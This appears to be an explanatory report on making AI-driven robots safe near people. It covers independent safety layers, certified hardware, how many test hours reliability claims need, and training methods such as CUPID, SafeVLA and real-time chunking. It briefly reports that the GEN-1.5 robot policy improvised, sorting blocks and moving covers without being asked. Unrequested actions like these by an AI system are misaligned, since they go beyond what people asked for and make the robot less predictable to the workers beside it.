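In *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, July 2026), Michael Bearman argues that AI may steer a robot but must never decide whether the robot stops before reaching a worker. He wants an independent layer to monitor distances, speed limits and emergencies using verifiable rules. According to MarketScale's *Robot safety is a survival skill, not a perk*, Bearman is chief administrative and safety officer at Vecna Robotics, which sells warehouse robots.

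Such a layer still works when the navigation network misreads the scene or stops running, which is important for the 3,000-pound (1,360 kg) vehicles Bearman has in mind. Engineers can also assess it with existing methods.

Separating AI from safety does not protect people from hazards that a system's designers never considered, as one of Bearman's own examples shows. In 2018, a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. The robot had done what its designers intended, but the safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying. Bearman recommends a risk assessment for each site, which he says a US standard for mobile robots now requires.

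Simple sensors also leave some known hazards uncovered. A laser scanner can measure that something is 0.9 m away, but it can't distinguish a person from a pallet or detect that a cup contains boiling water. The robot can treat every object as a person, which is safe but slow. There may be no simple sensor that works for the boiling water. If AI is banned from safety functions in that case, people's safety still depends on the learned pouring policy, which nobody has assessed as a safety function.

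An independent stop doesn't make a two-legged robot safe either if the robot falls over when it loses power, and Bearman notes that these robots can weigh up to 150 pounds (68 kg). *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that standards lag behind the technology.

### AI perception on certified hardware

NVIDIA takes nearly the opposite view. When it launched Halos for Robotics in June 2026, the company argued that safety methods built for structured spaces no longer work once robots leave their cages, and that "AI-driven safety is the key". Halos combines safety software with a computing module, IGX Thor. The module has a "safety island", a processor that is physically isolated from the main one and has its own power supply and clock. In one NVIDIA design, fixed cameras watch the workplace, a neural network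 detects people, and safety logic adjusts the robots' behaviour. This makes the network part of the safety function, at level A1.

NVIDIA calls the island "SIL 3 capable", meaning that a designer could use it in a SIL 3 safety function if the rest of the chain also qualifies. The term does not imply that any such function has been certified. The company also reports more than 30 certificates and assessment reports from its work on vehicles, and says that the testing organisations TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland have confirmed compliance for vehicles and robotics. NVIDIA says the operating software is certified to automotive standards and available to robot makers for early access. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building the platform into its system for detecting people, but none of the certificates or assessments described here certifies a network that detects people around a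 robot.

Hardware checks can detect a damaged memory cell or an overheating chip, but they don't catch the most worrying failures, such as when a network running on a working processor overlooks a crouching person. Suppose a network misses one person in 10,000, and 20 people an hour approach the robot. That makes 0.002 dangerous failures an hour, or 2,000 times the limit for PL d, even if the hardware never fails.

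An independent second detector can help a great deal. If it misses one person in 1,000, and its misses are unrelated to the first detector's, both fail for only one person in ten million. But poor light or unusual clothing may cause both to fail. If just 1% of the first detector's misses happen in conditions where the second always fails, the joint rate rises to about one in 910,000, eleven times as high. Even if the misses were unrelated, 20 people an hour would mean $2 \times 10^{-6}$ dangerous failures an hour, still above the limit for PL d.

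A human supervisor may not solve the problem. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from a cautious automated car because they haven't noticed the black ice.

### Placing the model beneath certified limits

In a third approach, a vision-language-action model does the task while a separate system enforces certified limits on speed, force and workspace. The survey by Li and colleagues lists certified robustness over a robot's whole motion as an open problem, so certifying the model instead is not yet realistic.

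This arrangement fits the regulation's wording on movement space and is intended to meet TR 5469's level D. It is compatible with Bearman's rule but leaves open whether a network may detect the people the limits protect.

Limits on a robot's speed and workspace don't prevent harm that the model can do within them. A robot can hand someone the wrong medicine, leave a knife at the edge of a table or pour boiling water over someone's hand, all at a permitted speed and inside the permitted space. A limit such as "keep the spout half a metre away from people" would prevent the scald, but only if something reliably detects people. If a laser scanner can't do this at table height, the designer may need a neural network after all.

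How much such a network has to be trusted depends on whether it can only tighten the fixed limits or also relax them. Suppose the arm may never exceed 0.25 m/s, a speed the engineer has shown to be acceptable for contact in this application, and a network slows it further when it detects a child. If the network fails to detect the child, the robot loses an extra precaution but still stays within that limit. TR 5469 places AI that provides this kind of additional risk reduction at level C, if its failure isn't critical to the acceptable risk.

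If the network instead allows the arm to move at 1.0 m/s whenever it detects nobody, one missed person can lead to a collision at four times the justified speed. The productivity gains come from this faster movement, and NVIDIA advertises higher efficiency for robots that adapt to the people around them. But the network then performs the safety function, so its developers have to show that it fails to detect people rarely enough.

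## How reliable are learned policies today, and what can testing show?

The best published success rates for learned policies are around 99%, on a few simple tasks that the developers chose and scored themselves. On tasks or robots that a policy hasn't trained on, even a leading model may succeed only 60% to 80% of the time. A factory can often accept such rates if the robot's mistakes do little harm. Showing that a policy rarely endangers anyone is much harder, because the lower the required failure rate, the longer the robot must run to demonstrate it.

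### Figures from the developers

Generalist's *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, presents a model of the same name from a company that builds general-purpose robot policies. Generalist pretrained the model on half a million hours of data, recorded with devices that people wore during everyday activities, and then added about an hour of robot data for each task. It compared the result with its previous model, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

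| Task | GEN-1 | GEN-0 | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-1's run without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 99% | 50% | 2% | over 200 |
| Folding boxes | 99% | 81% | 13% | over 200 |
| Packing phones | 99% | 62% | 42% | over 100 |
| Average | 99% | 64% | 19% | |

GEN-1 also folded 86 T-shirts and packed over 1,800 blocks without anyone stepping in. Generalist gives no trial counts for the percentages. It acknowledges that other tasks fell short of 99% and that some would need more than 99% to be useful.

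The percentages and the runs don't obviously fit together. At a success rate of exactly 99%, the chance of 200 successes in a row is $0.99^{200}$, or 13%, and the chance of all three runs in the table at the first try is below 1%. Perhaps the true rates are higher than 99%. The robot may also have got some items wrong and carried on, since "without intervention" doesn't mean without failure, or the company may have picked the runs from longer recordings.

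A policy's success rate depends heavily on how much training it has had on the task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports tests on ten short tasks such as opening a jar. After one demonstration and no further training, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%.

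GEN-1.5 also improvises. After Generalist trained it to put a block into a bowl, the robot sometimes removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl, then put the paper back. Some versions sorted the blocks by colour without being asked. This behaviour was stronger in models with less task-specific training. It can raise the success rate but make the robot harder for a person beside it to predict. Generalist writes in its account of GEN-1 that improvised behaviour is sometimes a liability.

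Physical Intelligence tested whether its π0.7 model, also from April 2026, could transfer a skill to a different robot. The company had collected most of its folding data on light two-armed robots, and none on the pair of longer, much heavier industrial arms used in the test. The policy succeeded in 80% of its attempts to fold a shirt that started flat on the table, with computer-generated images of the next steps as guidance. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who steered the same arms remotely and had never folded a shirt with them, succeeded in 80.6% of theirs.

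Each operator made three attempts. If 24 of the 30 attempts succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the operators' success rate is 61% to 92%, so their true rate could easily be ten percentage points above or below the policy's. No whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6%, so the company must have counted or averaged in some other way. π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and it succeeded 60% to 80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot.

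Many of π0.7's other results are scores. In the zucchini-slicing task, a robot earns one point each for picking up the knife correctly, cutting thin, even slices and putting the knife back safely. A robot that sliced perfectly but dropped the knife next to someone's hand would score two out of three, the same as one that cut uneven slices but put the knife back safely.

The hardware figures sometimes given next to such results describe the arm and are not evidence for the policy. Elite Robots (2026), which supplied arms for work on GEN-1, lists a mean time between failures of 100,000 hours and a repeatability of ±0.02 mm alongside the model's runs of boxes and blocks. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so a robot that did nothing else would make about 300 attempts an hour. At a 99% success rate, it would fail about three times an hour, which is roughly 300,000 times the arm's listed failure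 rate.

### Digit's working hours

Agility's humanoid robot Digit has a longer working record. According to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, Agility claims that earlier models have worked over 65,000 hours for customers such as GXO, Schaeffler and Amazon. At one GXO warehouse, Digit has moved over 100,000 plastic crates, known as totes, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment*. TecnoAndroid reports an accuracy of about 98% there. If this is the share of totes that Digit handled correctly, it mishandled about 2,000.

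Only part of the system is learned. According to NVIDIA, Agility trains Digit's whole-body control models, which coordinate its limbs, in simulation. A fleet platform, Agility Arc, coordinates the robot's work with conveyors and other machines. It isn't clear from these accounts whether learned or conventional software decides how to grip a tote and where to put it, so we can't treat the 98% as the reliability of a learned policy.

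The 65,000 hours are also weak evidence about safety near people. Industrial humanoids often work behind safety barriers today, as eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* notes, so they can't hit anyone even when they move badly. Agility designed the next model, Digit 5, to work without barriers. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* describes a separate safety controller that makes the robot respond when someone gets too close, and reports that early access is expected to start in the first half of 2027. Agility says the robot has passed an independent safety assessment on a customer's production line, but that assessment covered the design and doesn't provide a record of hours among people.

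### Blinded comparisons

Developers who test their own policies make many small decisions that can bias the result in their favour, such as where to put the object, when to give up on an attempt and whether a crooked fold counts. To guard against this, testers for the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) ran the policies in random order without knowing which one was controlling the robot. Over about 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated rollouts, policies pretrained on many tasks were more successful and more robust than single-task policies, and needed less data to learn new tasks.

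The institute typically ran 50 real rollouts per policy and task, which is a lot for robotics but not enough to detect modest differences. Suppose one policy truly succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about

$$n = (1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times \frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2}{(0.9 - 0.8)^2} \approx 155$$

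rollouts with each policy, where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 50 rollouts each, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 41%. Distinguishing 99% from 98% takes some 1,800 rollouts with each policy.

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) let testers choose the tasks in *RoboArena*. People at seven universities picked their own objects and surroundings, ran two policies without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. The team used more than 600 of these pairwise evaluations to rank seven policies. The blinding was important because some of the organisers had helped develop policies in the ranking.

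A ranking doesn't show how reliable the best policy is. If one policy succeeds 30% of the time and another 20%, the better one wins 63% of the comparisons in which only one of them succeeds. Two policies that succeed 99% and 98.3% of the time give the same 63%.

### What a run of successes proves

If a policy fails with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently of the others, it succeeds $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen 200 successes and no failures can reject, at 95% confidence, every value of $p$ that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains satisfies

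$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.0149 .$$

So 200 successes without failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. The bound is approximately $3/n$, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to $-3$. If GEN-1 succeeded on every item in its runs, the results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.4% for the 86 T-shirts and up to 0.17% for the 1,800 blocks.

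When a test includes $k$ failures, the tester instead finds the $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have had a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05 .$$

A company can report a 99% success rate after one failure in 100 attempts or ten in 1,000, but the number of trials matters a lot. The true failure rate could be as high as 4.7% in the first case, but only about 1.7% in the second.

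The bound also assumes that the tester decided beforehand which attempts to count. A robot that fails 2% of the time, more than the 1.5% allowed by the bound, will still eventually produce a streak of 200 successes. On average this takes about 2,800 attempts, or less than ten hours of folding at 12 seconds a box. A developer therefore can't apply the formula to the best streak in a long recording.

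Assuming that attempts are independent is an even bigger problem, because attempts made on the same afternoon share the light, the camera position and perhaps the batch of boxes. Suppose 200 attempts come from ten sessions of 20, and outcomes within a session have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of attempts by $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, which leaves the equivalent of 69 independent attempts and a bound of about 4%. If all 200 come from one session, no correction can show how the policy would do in another. In the altered LIBERO tests, moving the camera was enough to ruin some policies' performance.

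### From attempts to hours

For dangerous failures, the usual unit is the hour of operation. If they occur at a constant average rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three for hours:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T} .$$

To show that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, a tester therefore needs 3 million hours without one. The last column below assumes 100 robots that each run 20 hours a day:

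| Rate to demonstrate (per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| below $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | 15 days |
| below $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 5 months |
| below $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 4 years |
| below $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 41 years |

Even if Digit had no dangerous failures in its 65,000 hours, that would show only that its rate of dangerous failures is below $3/65{,}000$ per hour, or about 5 per 100,000 hours. The bound doesn't strictly apply to any one generation of the robot, because the total combines hours from several.

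A robot can also be good enough and still fail the test. If its true rate is exactly one dangerous failure per million hours, it has only a 5% chance of running for 3 million hours without one. A robot with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74% chance. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim.

These rates resemble the PFH bands, but those bands apply to safety functions. The comparison therefore matters only where people's safety depends on the policy itself, as when a robot pours boiling water next to someone's hand.

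NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) already made this argument about aircraft control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If such software is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single test unit that just meets this limit would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units running in parallel, the average wait would still be 114 years.

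Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the falling number of bugs that testers find, but at such low failure rates, a trustworthy extrapolation also needs too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. This helps only if the versions rarely fail together, and checking that takes about as long as testing one very reliable program. A designer who uses two networks to detect people has the same difficulty showing that they rarely fail together.

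Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, applied the statistics to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is no worse, developers would have to drive

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years at an average of 25 mph, day and night. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far longer. The uncertainty in a count of $k$ events is about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$ of the count, so the developers would need to observe about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. The same 100 cars would need 400 years.

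Both calculations show that operating hours alone can't establish whether the systems are safe before they go into use. They don't show that the systems are unsafe. People who think testing can do better have proposed several ways to reduce the hours needed, each of which relies on an assumption instead.

### What can replace the hours?

Simulation is the obvious candidate. A thousand simulated robots running at normal speed would cover 3 million hours in about four months, and nobody would get hurt. But the resulting bound applies to failures in the simulator. A real failure either also occurs in the matching simulated run or it doesn't, so

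$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{real failure, simulated success}) .$$

Estimating the last term requires tests on a real robot. If an engineer repeats 200 simulated runs on a real robot and never finds a failure that the simulator missed, that term could still be as high as 1.5%. Without a further argument for the simulator's accuracy, even a billion simulated runs wouldn't lower that limit. Robots that handle objects depend heavily on friction and contact, which are hard to simulate.

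Simulation can realistically reduce hardware testing by a modest amount. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela and colleagues (2025) used a small set of paired hardware and simulation runs to correct the bias in a larger set of simulated runs. They needed 20% to 25% less hardware testing to estimate average success with the same precision.

Engineers can also save time by staging rare situations on purpose. Suppose a dangerous failure can only happen when someone reaches across the robot's path, and that this occurs once in 1,000 hours. An engineer could stage the situation 3,000 times with a dummy hand. If the robot never hits it, the failure rate per encounter is below one in 1,000, and the rate per hour is below

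$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 10^{-6} .$$

At five minutes per test, this takes 250 hours instead of 3 million. It is probably the strongest of these replies for a robot with a narrow task. It requires the engineer to know how often people reach across and to reproduce how they do it, including when they are carrying a tray or wearing a glove that resembles the object.

Above all, the list of dangerous situations has to be complete. Engineers probably wouldn't have listed the bear repellent in the New Jersey warehouse, for example. Even if they observe the workplace for 3,000 hours without seeing a dangerous situation that isn't on their list, such situations could still arise as often as once in 1,000 hours. The staged tests don't show how the policy would handle them.

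Sequential tests save trials in a different way, by letting the tester stop early when one policy is clearly better. With an ordinary test, a tester who checks the results five times during an experiment and stops as soon as the difference looks significant raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. A sequential test keeps the total risk at 5% by setting a stricter threshold for each check.

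Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) designed a sequential test for comparing robot policies in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential tests, and it saved the most trials when the policies performed similarly. The test assumes that conditions stay the same throughout, so the tester has to alternate the policies or randomise their order. Otherwise, a gripper that wears out during the day could make the second policy look worse.

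This helps decide which of two policies folds more shirts, but it does little to show that dangerous failures are rare. A robot at the limit of one dangerous failure per million hours would still have a 37% chance of running for 1 million hours without one. No stopping rule can make those hours stronger evidence of safety, but a sequential test can reject a dangerous robot early.

Fleet data come from robots that are already at work. A fleet of 1,000 robots running 20 hours a day accumulates 3 million hours of operation in five months, which can include conditions that no one would have thought to test in a laboratory. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes plans to measure how its AI fails and to monitor deployed robots for declining performance and unforeseen conditions. However, anyone working near the robots during data collection is exposed to the risk being measured.

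Operating hours count as evidence only if someone records every dangerous failure, including near misses in which a person happened to pull their arm away. The hours must also reflect how the policy performs without human help. A laundry-folding company quoted by Physical Intelligence tracks how often its remote specialists intervene. If a specialist stops a bad movement in time and the log shows no failure, the record measures the combined performance of the policy and the specialist, so the company can't use it to justify removing the specialist.

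Running 1,000 robots with identical weights does not amount to 1,000 independent tests. If a supplier starts using shiny tape on its boxes and the policy mistakes the reflection for an edge, the whole fleet may start to fail on the same day. Months of failure-free operation before the change couldn't have revealed this problem.

### When the software changes

These bounds apply only to the policy as tested. Retraining replaces the weights, and the Push-T tests showed that even a new random seed can change what a policy does.

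Developers nevertheless want to update often. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, October 2026) announced a service that lets other companies fine-tune Physical Intelligence's models and run them over the internet. The company presents rapid updates to the underlying models as an advantage, and for task success they probably are. But if each monthly version had to complete its own 3 million failure-free hours before the next one replaced it, about 4,100 robots would have to run around the clock.

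A change outside the weights can have the same effect. A policy that passed its tests on a computer next to the robot may react more slowly when it runs in a distant data centre, because the camera images take longer to reach it. Some of the service's early users had trouble with their network connections.

Developers can keep the evidence valid by freezing the tested version, but this also freezes its known faults. They can instead repeat a fixed set of staged tests after each update, which works for the situations in the set. They can also count the hours logged on the old version by assuming that the new one is at least as safe. That may often be true, since developers retrain policies to improve them, but it assumes the safety that the hours were supposed to show. Evidence about a separate speed limit or gate switch stays valid longer because retraining the policy doesn't change those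 parts.

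## How can the policy itself be made less variable, and can its limits be proved?

Engineers can reduce a policy's variation by selecting its demonstrations, changing how they train it, or changing how the robot's software joins its outputs into motion. These methods can raise the success rate and make the robot steadier, but almost none sets a limit that the policy can't exceed. Mathematical proofs have established such limits, but only for networks far smaller than a typical policy that works from camera images.

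### Selecting the demonstrations

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how each demonstration affects the policy's success, regardless of how the demonstration looks. Removing demonstrations that look hesitant or unusual is the obvious way to make behaviour more consistent, but it can discard clumsy ones that teach the policy something useful and keep elegant ones that teach it a habit that fails later.

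They ask how the policy's expected return $J$ would change if training gave a demonstration $\xi$ slightly more weight $\epsilon$:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{dJ}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla_\theta J^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\xi).$$

Here $\ell(\xi)$ is the policy's error on that demonstration and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. The last two factors give the shift in the network's weights $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta J$ gives the effect of that shift on the return.

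Nobody can calculate $\nabla_\theta J$ directly, because it depends on the physics of the task, so Agia and colleagues estimate it from rollouts. They score each success as $+1$ and each failure as $-1$. For every action the robot took, their software estimates how strongly each demonstration pushed the policy towards it. Suppose these influences add up to 0.3 and 0.1 in two successful rollouts, and to 0.6 and 0.4 in two failures. The demonstration's score is

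$$\frac{0.3 + 0.1 - 0.6 - 0.4}{4} = -0.15,$$

so the policy would probably do better without it.

In one experiment, a robot had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. In the demonstrations, the horizontal pull happened to be more common in front of a white background. The trained policy therefore often pulled horizontally in front of white backgrounds even when another book lay on top, and that book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of rollouts, and in 84% after CUPID removed demonstrations that encouraged this behavior. With only 25 rollouts, the second figure is compatible with a true rate from 64% to 95%, but chance is unlikely to explain so large an improvement.

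The amount of data an engineer can safely remove varies widely. On one simulated task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, while on another, removing almost any of them made the policy worse. The calculation takes about as much computing time as training the policy, and the engineer still has to decide how many demonstrations to remove. The method improves the average result but puts no limit on any single motion.

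### Limiting how sharply the output can change

Another approach is to stop small changes in the input from causing large changes in the output. A policy $\pi$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $K$ if, for any two observations $o_1$ and $o_2$,

$$\lVert \pi(o_1) - \pi(o_2) \rVert \le K\, \lVert o_1 - o_2 \rVert .$$

If the observation is the measured position of a mug and $K = 2$, a measurement error of 5 mm can move the robot's target by at most 10 mm. This limit holds for every pair of observations, including pairs that nobody tested.

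However, smoothness doesn't solve the problem of the obstacle that a hand can pass on either side. The policy in the earlier example moved its target from 0.3 m left to 0.3 m right when the starting position changed by 1 mm, which corresponds to $K = 600$. With $K = 2$, the same shift must be spread over at least 0.3 m of starting positions. If the obstacle is 0.2 m wide, the smoother policy aims at it from a band of starting positions at least 10 cm wide, compared with a third of a millimetre for the abrupt policy. Smoothness makes the robot's response to small disturbances more predictable, but here it also makes a collision much more likely.

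Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard (*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), so no known method does it efficiently for all networks. Multiplying the largest amplification of each layer gives an easy upper bound, so three layers that each amplify by at most 2 give $K \le 8$. Such bounds are usually far too pessimistic for deep networks.

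Most researchers instead add a penalty to the training loss. A well-known method called CAPS uses two, which *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) describes as temporal and spatial. The temporal penalty grows with the difference between the actions at successive moments. The spatial penalty grows with the difference between the actions for the current state and for a randomly disturbed copy of it. Both tend to lower $K$, but they don't guarantee any particular value, because the trained policy can still change its actions abruptly wherever the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty.

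Lipschitz-constrained policies, despite their name, often rely on a penalty too. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) reports that their training typically penalises the gradient of the policy's log-likelihood with respect to the observation, and that researchers have used them on humanoid robots mainly to reduce oscillation. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) points out that this penalty requires second-order derivatives, which add computation to training. Networks with smoothness built into their structure instead need more computing time while the robot runs, which is a problem for small onboard computers.

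Even a known $K$ would be hard to interpret for a camera-driven policy, because the distance between images is a sum over pixels. A shadow across the table can change more pixels than a hand reaching into the robot's path.

### Practising after imitation

A policy trained by imitation can at best match its demonstrations. Reinforcement learning lets it practise on the robot and learn which of its behaviours work. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model called $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ this way.

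They first train a second network to estimate, from the camera images, how many steps remain until the task succeeds. This makes it possible to judge parts of a rollout separately. Suppose the estimate is 500 steps, and after the robot has worked for 50 steps it is 400. The robot has used 50 steps to get 100 steps closer, so those actions have an advantage of $+50$. If it drops the shirt instead and the estimate rises to 700, the advantage is

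$$500 - 50 - 700 = -250 .$$

The software labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. It then trains the policy on all the data, including the failures, with the label as an extra text input. When the robot is working, the software always supplies the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of action that turned out well in the past. Operators can also take over during practice, and the software always labels their corrections positive.

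This usually narrows the policy's choices. If it originally passed an obstacle equally often on either side, but 80% of the actions on the left earned the positive label and only 20% of those on the right, the relabelled policy goes left 80% of the time. A setting $\beta$ can sharpen the preference further:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi(a \mid o) \left( \frac{\pi(a \mid \text{positive}, o)}{\pi(a \mid o)} \right)^{\beta} .$$

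With $\beta = 2$, the share that goes left rises to 94%. Amin and colleagues normally used $\beta = 1$, because high values can push actions to the extremes of what the policy has learned and make the robot's behaviour aggressive.

On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso and folding varied laundry, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Both the results and the reward measure task success. The reward subtracts one point for every step and the same large constant for any failure, so a spilled cup receives the same penalty whether or not it scalds someone.

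### Training under a cost limit

Safety can have its own term in training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, deliberately provoke unsafe behaviour from a vision-language-action model and then train it as a constrained Markov decision process. In this formulation, the policy has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping one or more safety costs within a budget:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\pi_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_j}(\pi_\theta) \le d_j \ \text{ for every } j .$$

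$J_R$ is the expected total reward per rollout, $J_{C_j}$ is the expected total of the $j$-th safety cost, and $d_j$ is its budget. For example, a cost could be 1 for each collision.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to subtract the excess cost from the reward, multiplied by a number $\lambda_j$ that changes during training:

$$J_R(\pi_\theta) - \sum_j \lambda_j \left( J_{C_j}(\pi_\theta) - d_j \right).$$

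If the robot averages 0.05 collisions per rollout and the budget is 0.01, the software raises $\lambda$, which increases the penalty for each collision, until the average comes down. If the robot stays below the budget, $\lambda$ falls and training gives more weight to the task again.

The limit applies to an average, so a limit of 0.01 collisions per attempt allows an average of three an hour on a robot that makes 300 attempts an hour. A light touch counts the same as a hard blow unless the designer weights them differently. The average is also measured under training conditions, so it can be higher in a new kitchen. *VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training makes safety a soft objective and has no mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot runs. *SafeVLA* claims that the learned behaviour carries over to unfamiliar conditions, based on long tasks in which a mobile robot handles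 objects.

According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), the multiplier method often leaves some violations or makes the policy too cautious. *ShieldVLA* instead trains another network to estimate from the images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training rewards only the task when the robot can, and only recovery when it is close to the point where it no longer could. Compared with *SafeVLA*, this reduced the safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks. Because a learned network estimates what is safe, this method doesn't guarantee a limit either.

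Training a policy to behave safely can be dangerous, because it learns from collisions that happen during training. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids this danger by training on videos that a network predicts, but those predictions may be wrong.

### Fixing the noise and joining the chunks

Engineers can also make a policy less variable without retraining it. The easiest way is to give a diffusion or flow-matching policy the same noise each time, which makes it deterministic apart from rounding. In tests by Pan and colleagues, replacing the random noise with zeros hardly changed the success rates.

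However, zero is a poor starting value for a policy that has kept two options. In the earlier example with one option at $-1$ and the other at $+1$, a sample that starts at exactly zero is not pushed towards either side, so it stays in the middle and the robot drives into the obstacle. A fixed value such as 0.5 avoids this and always sends the robot to the right. Even then, a slightly different camera image can lead to a different motion.

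Temporal ensembling smooths the motion by averaging overlapping predictions. The software queries the policy so often that several chunks contain a prediction for the same moment, and the robot executes their mean. If two chunks put the hand at 10.0 and 10.4 cm, it goes to 10.2 cm. Independent errors partly cancel, so averaging four predictions halves the typical error. But averaging fails when the chunks would take the robot around different sides of an obstacle. Averaging also caused the oscillations that stopped the real robot in the tests by Black and colleagues.

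Their alternative, real-time chunking, makes each new chunk continue the old one. Suppose a chunk has 16 actions, the robot has executed five of them, and computing the next chunk takes four steps. The old chunk still has 11 actions left. The robot will execute the first four of these during the computation, whatever the new chunk contains. So the software treats them as given and has the policy fill in the rest, much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a photograph:

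| Action in the new chunk | What the old chunk offers | Weight of the old plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Actions the robot executes in the meantime | 1 |
| 5 to 11 | A plan that can still change | 0.71, falling to 0.01 |
| 12 to 16 | Nothing, because it has ended | 0 |

At each step from noise to actions, the software estimates the finished chunk $\hat A$, compares it with the old plan $Y$, and adds a correction to the learned velocity $v$:

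$$v' = v + g\,(Y - \hat A)^{\top}\, \mathrm{diag}(W)\, \frac{\partial \hat A}{\partial A} .$$

$A$ is the unfinished chunk, $W$ contains the weights from the table, and $g$ is the strength of the correction. Black and colleagues cap $g$ to keep the correction stable. If the old chunk passes an obstacle on the left and the new noise alone would have led to the right, the correction pulls the early actions to the left. The network has learned to produce coherent movements, so the later actions usually go left too. When the robot reaches the fifth action, it switches to the new chunk without a large jump.

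The gradual weights are important because when Black and colleagues fixed only the actions the robot was certain to execute, the new chunk matched them less well and could still change sides. Even with the gradual weights, the correction encourages agreement but doesn't limit the size of a jump.

In 480 trials with a real two-armed robot, the robot completed tasks as quickly with 200 ms of added delay as without it when it used real-time chunking, but became slower when it paused between chunks. Real-time chunking raised the computing time per chunk from 76 to 97 ms. It also leaves a short period in which the robot can't react. At 50 actions a second, four fixed actions last 80 ms, and new camera images can't change them during that time.

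### When consistency makes a policy brittle

Consistency is a disadvantage when a policy's only way of doing a task stops working. Agia and colleagues measured this with a robot that had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. The demonstrations showed two methods, sliding the bin or picking it up and placing it, in a two-to-one ratio. The trained policy always slid the bin, much as most of the Push-T policies always went round the block the same way.

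The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, a change the camera couldn't see. Sliding no longer worked, and the policy failed in every rollout. When they used CUPID to reselect the demonstrations based on these failures, the new policy picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of rollouts.

Two other selection methods, which favoured consistent demonstrations, did not help. Picking up the bin involves more varied motions than sliding it, so both methods rated the pick-up demonstrations lower in quality, and the resulting policies kept sliding the bin. Favouring consistency did help when a robot had to tie a knot in a rope. The variation there came from poor technique, whereas in the bin task it came from a second valid way of doing the task. An engineer can't distinguish these two causes by measuring how much the demonstrations differ.

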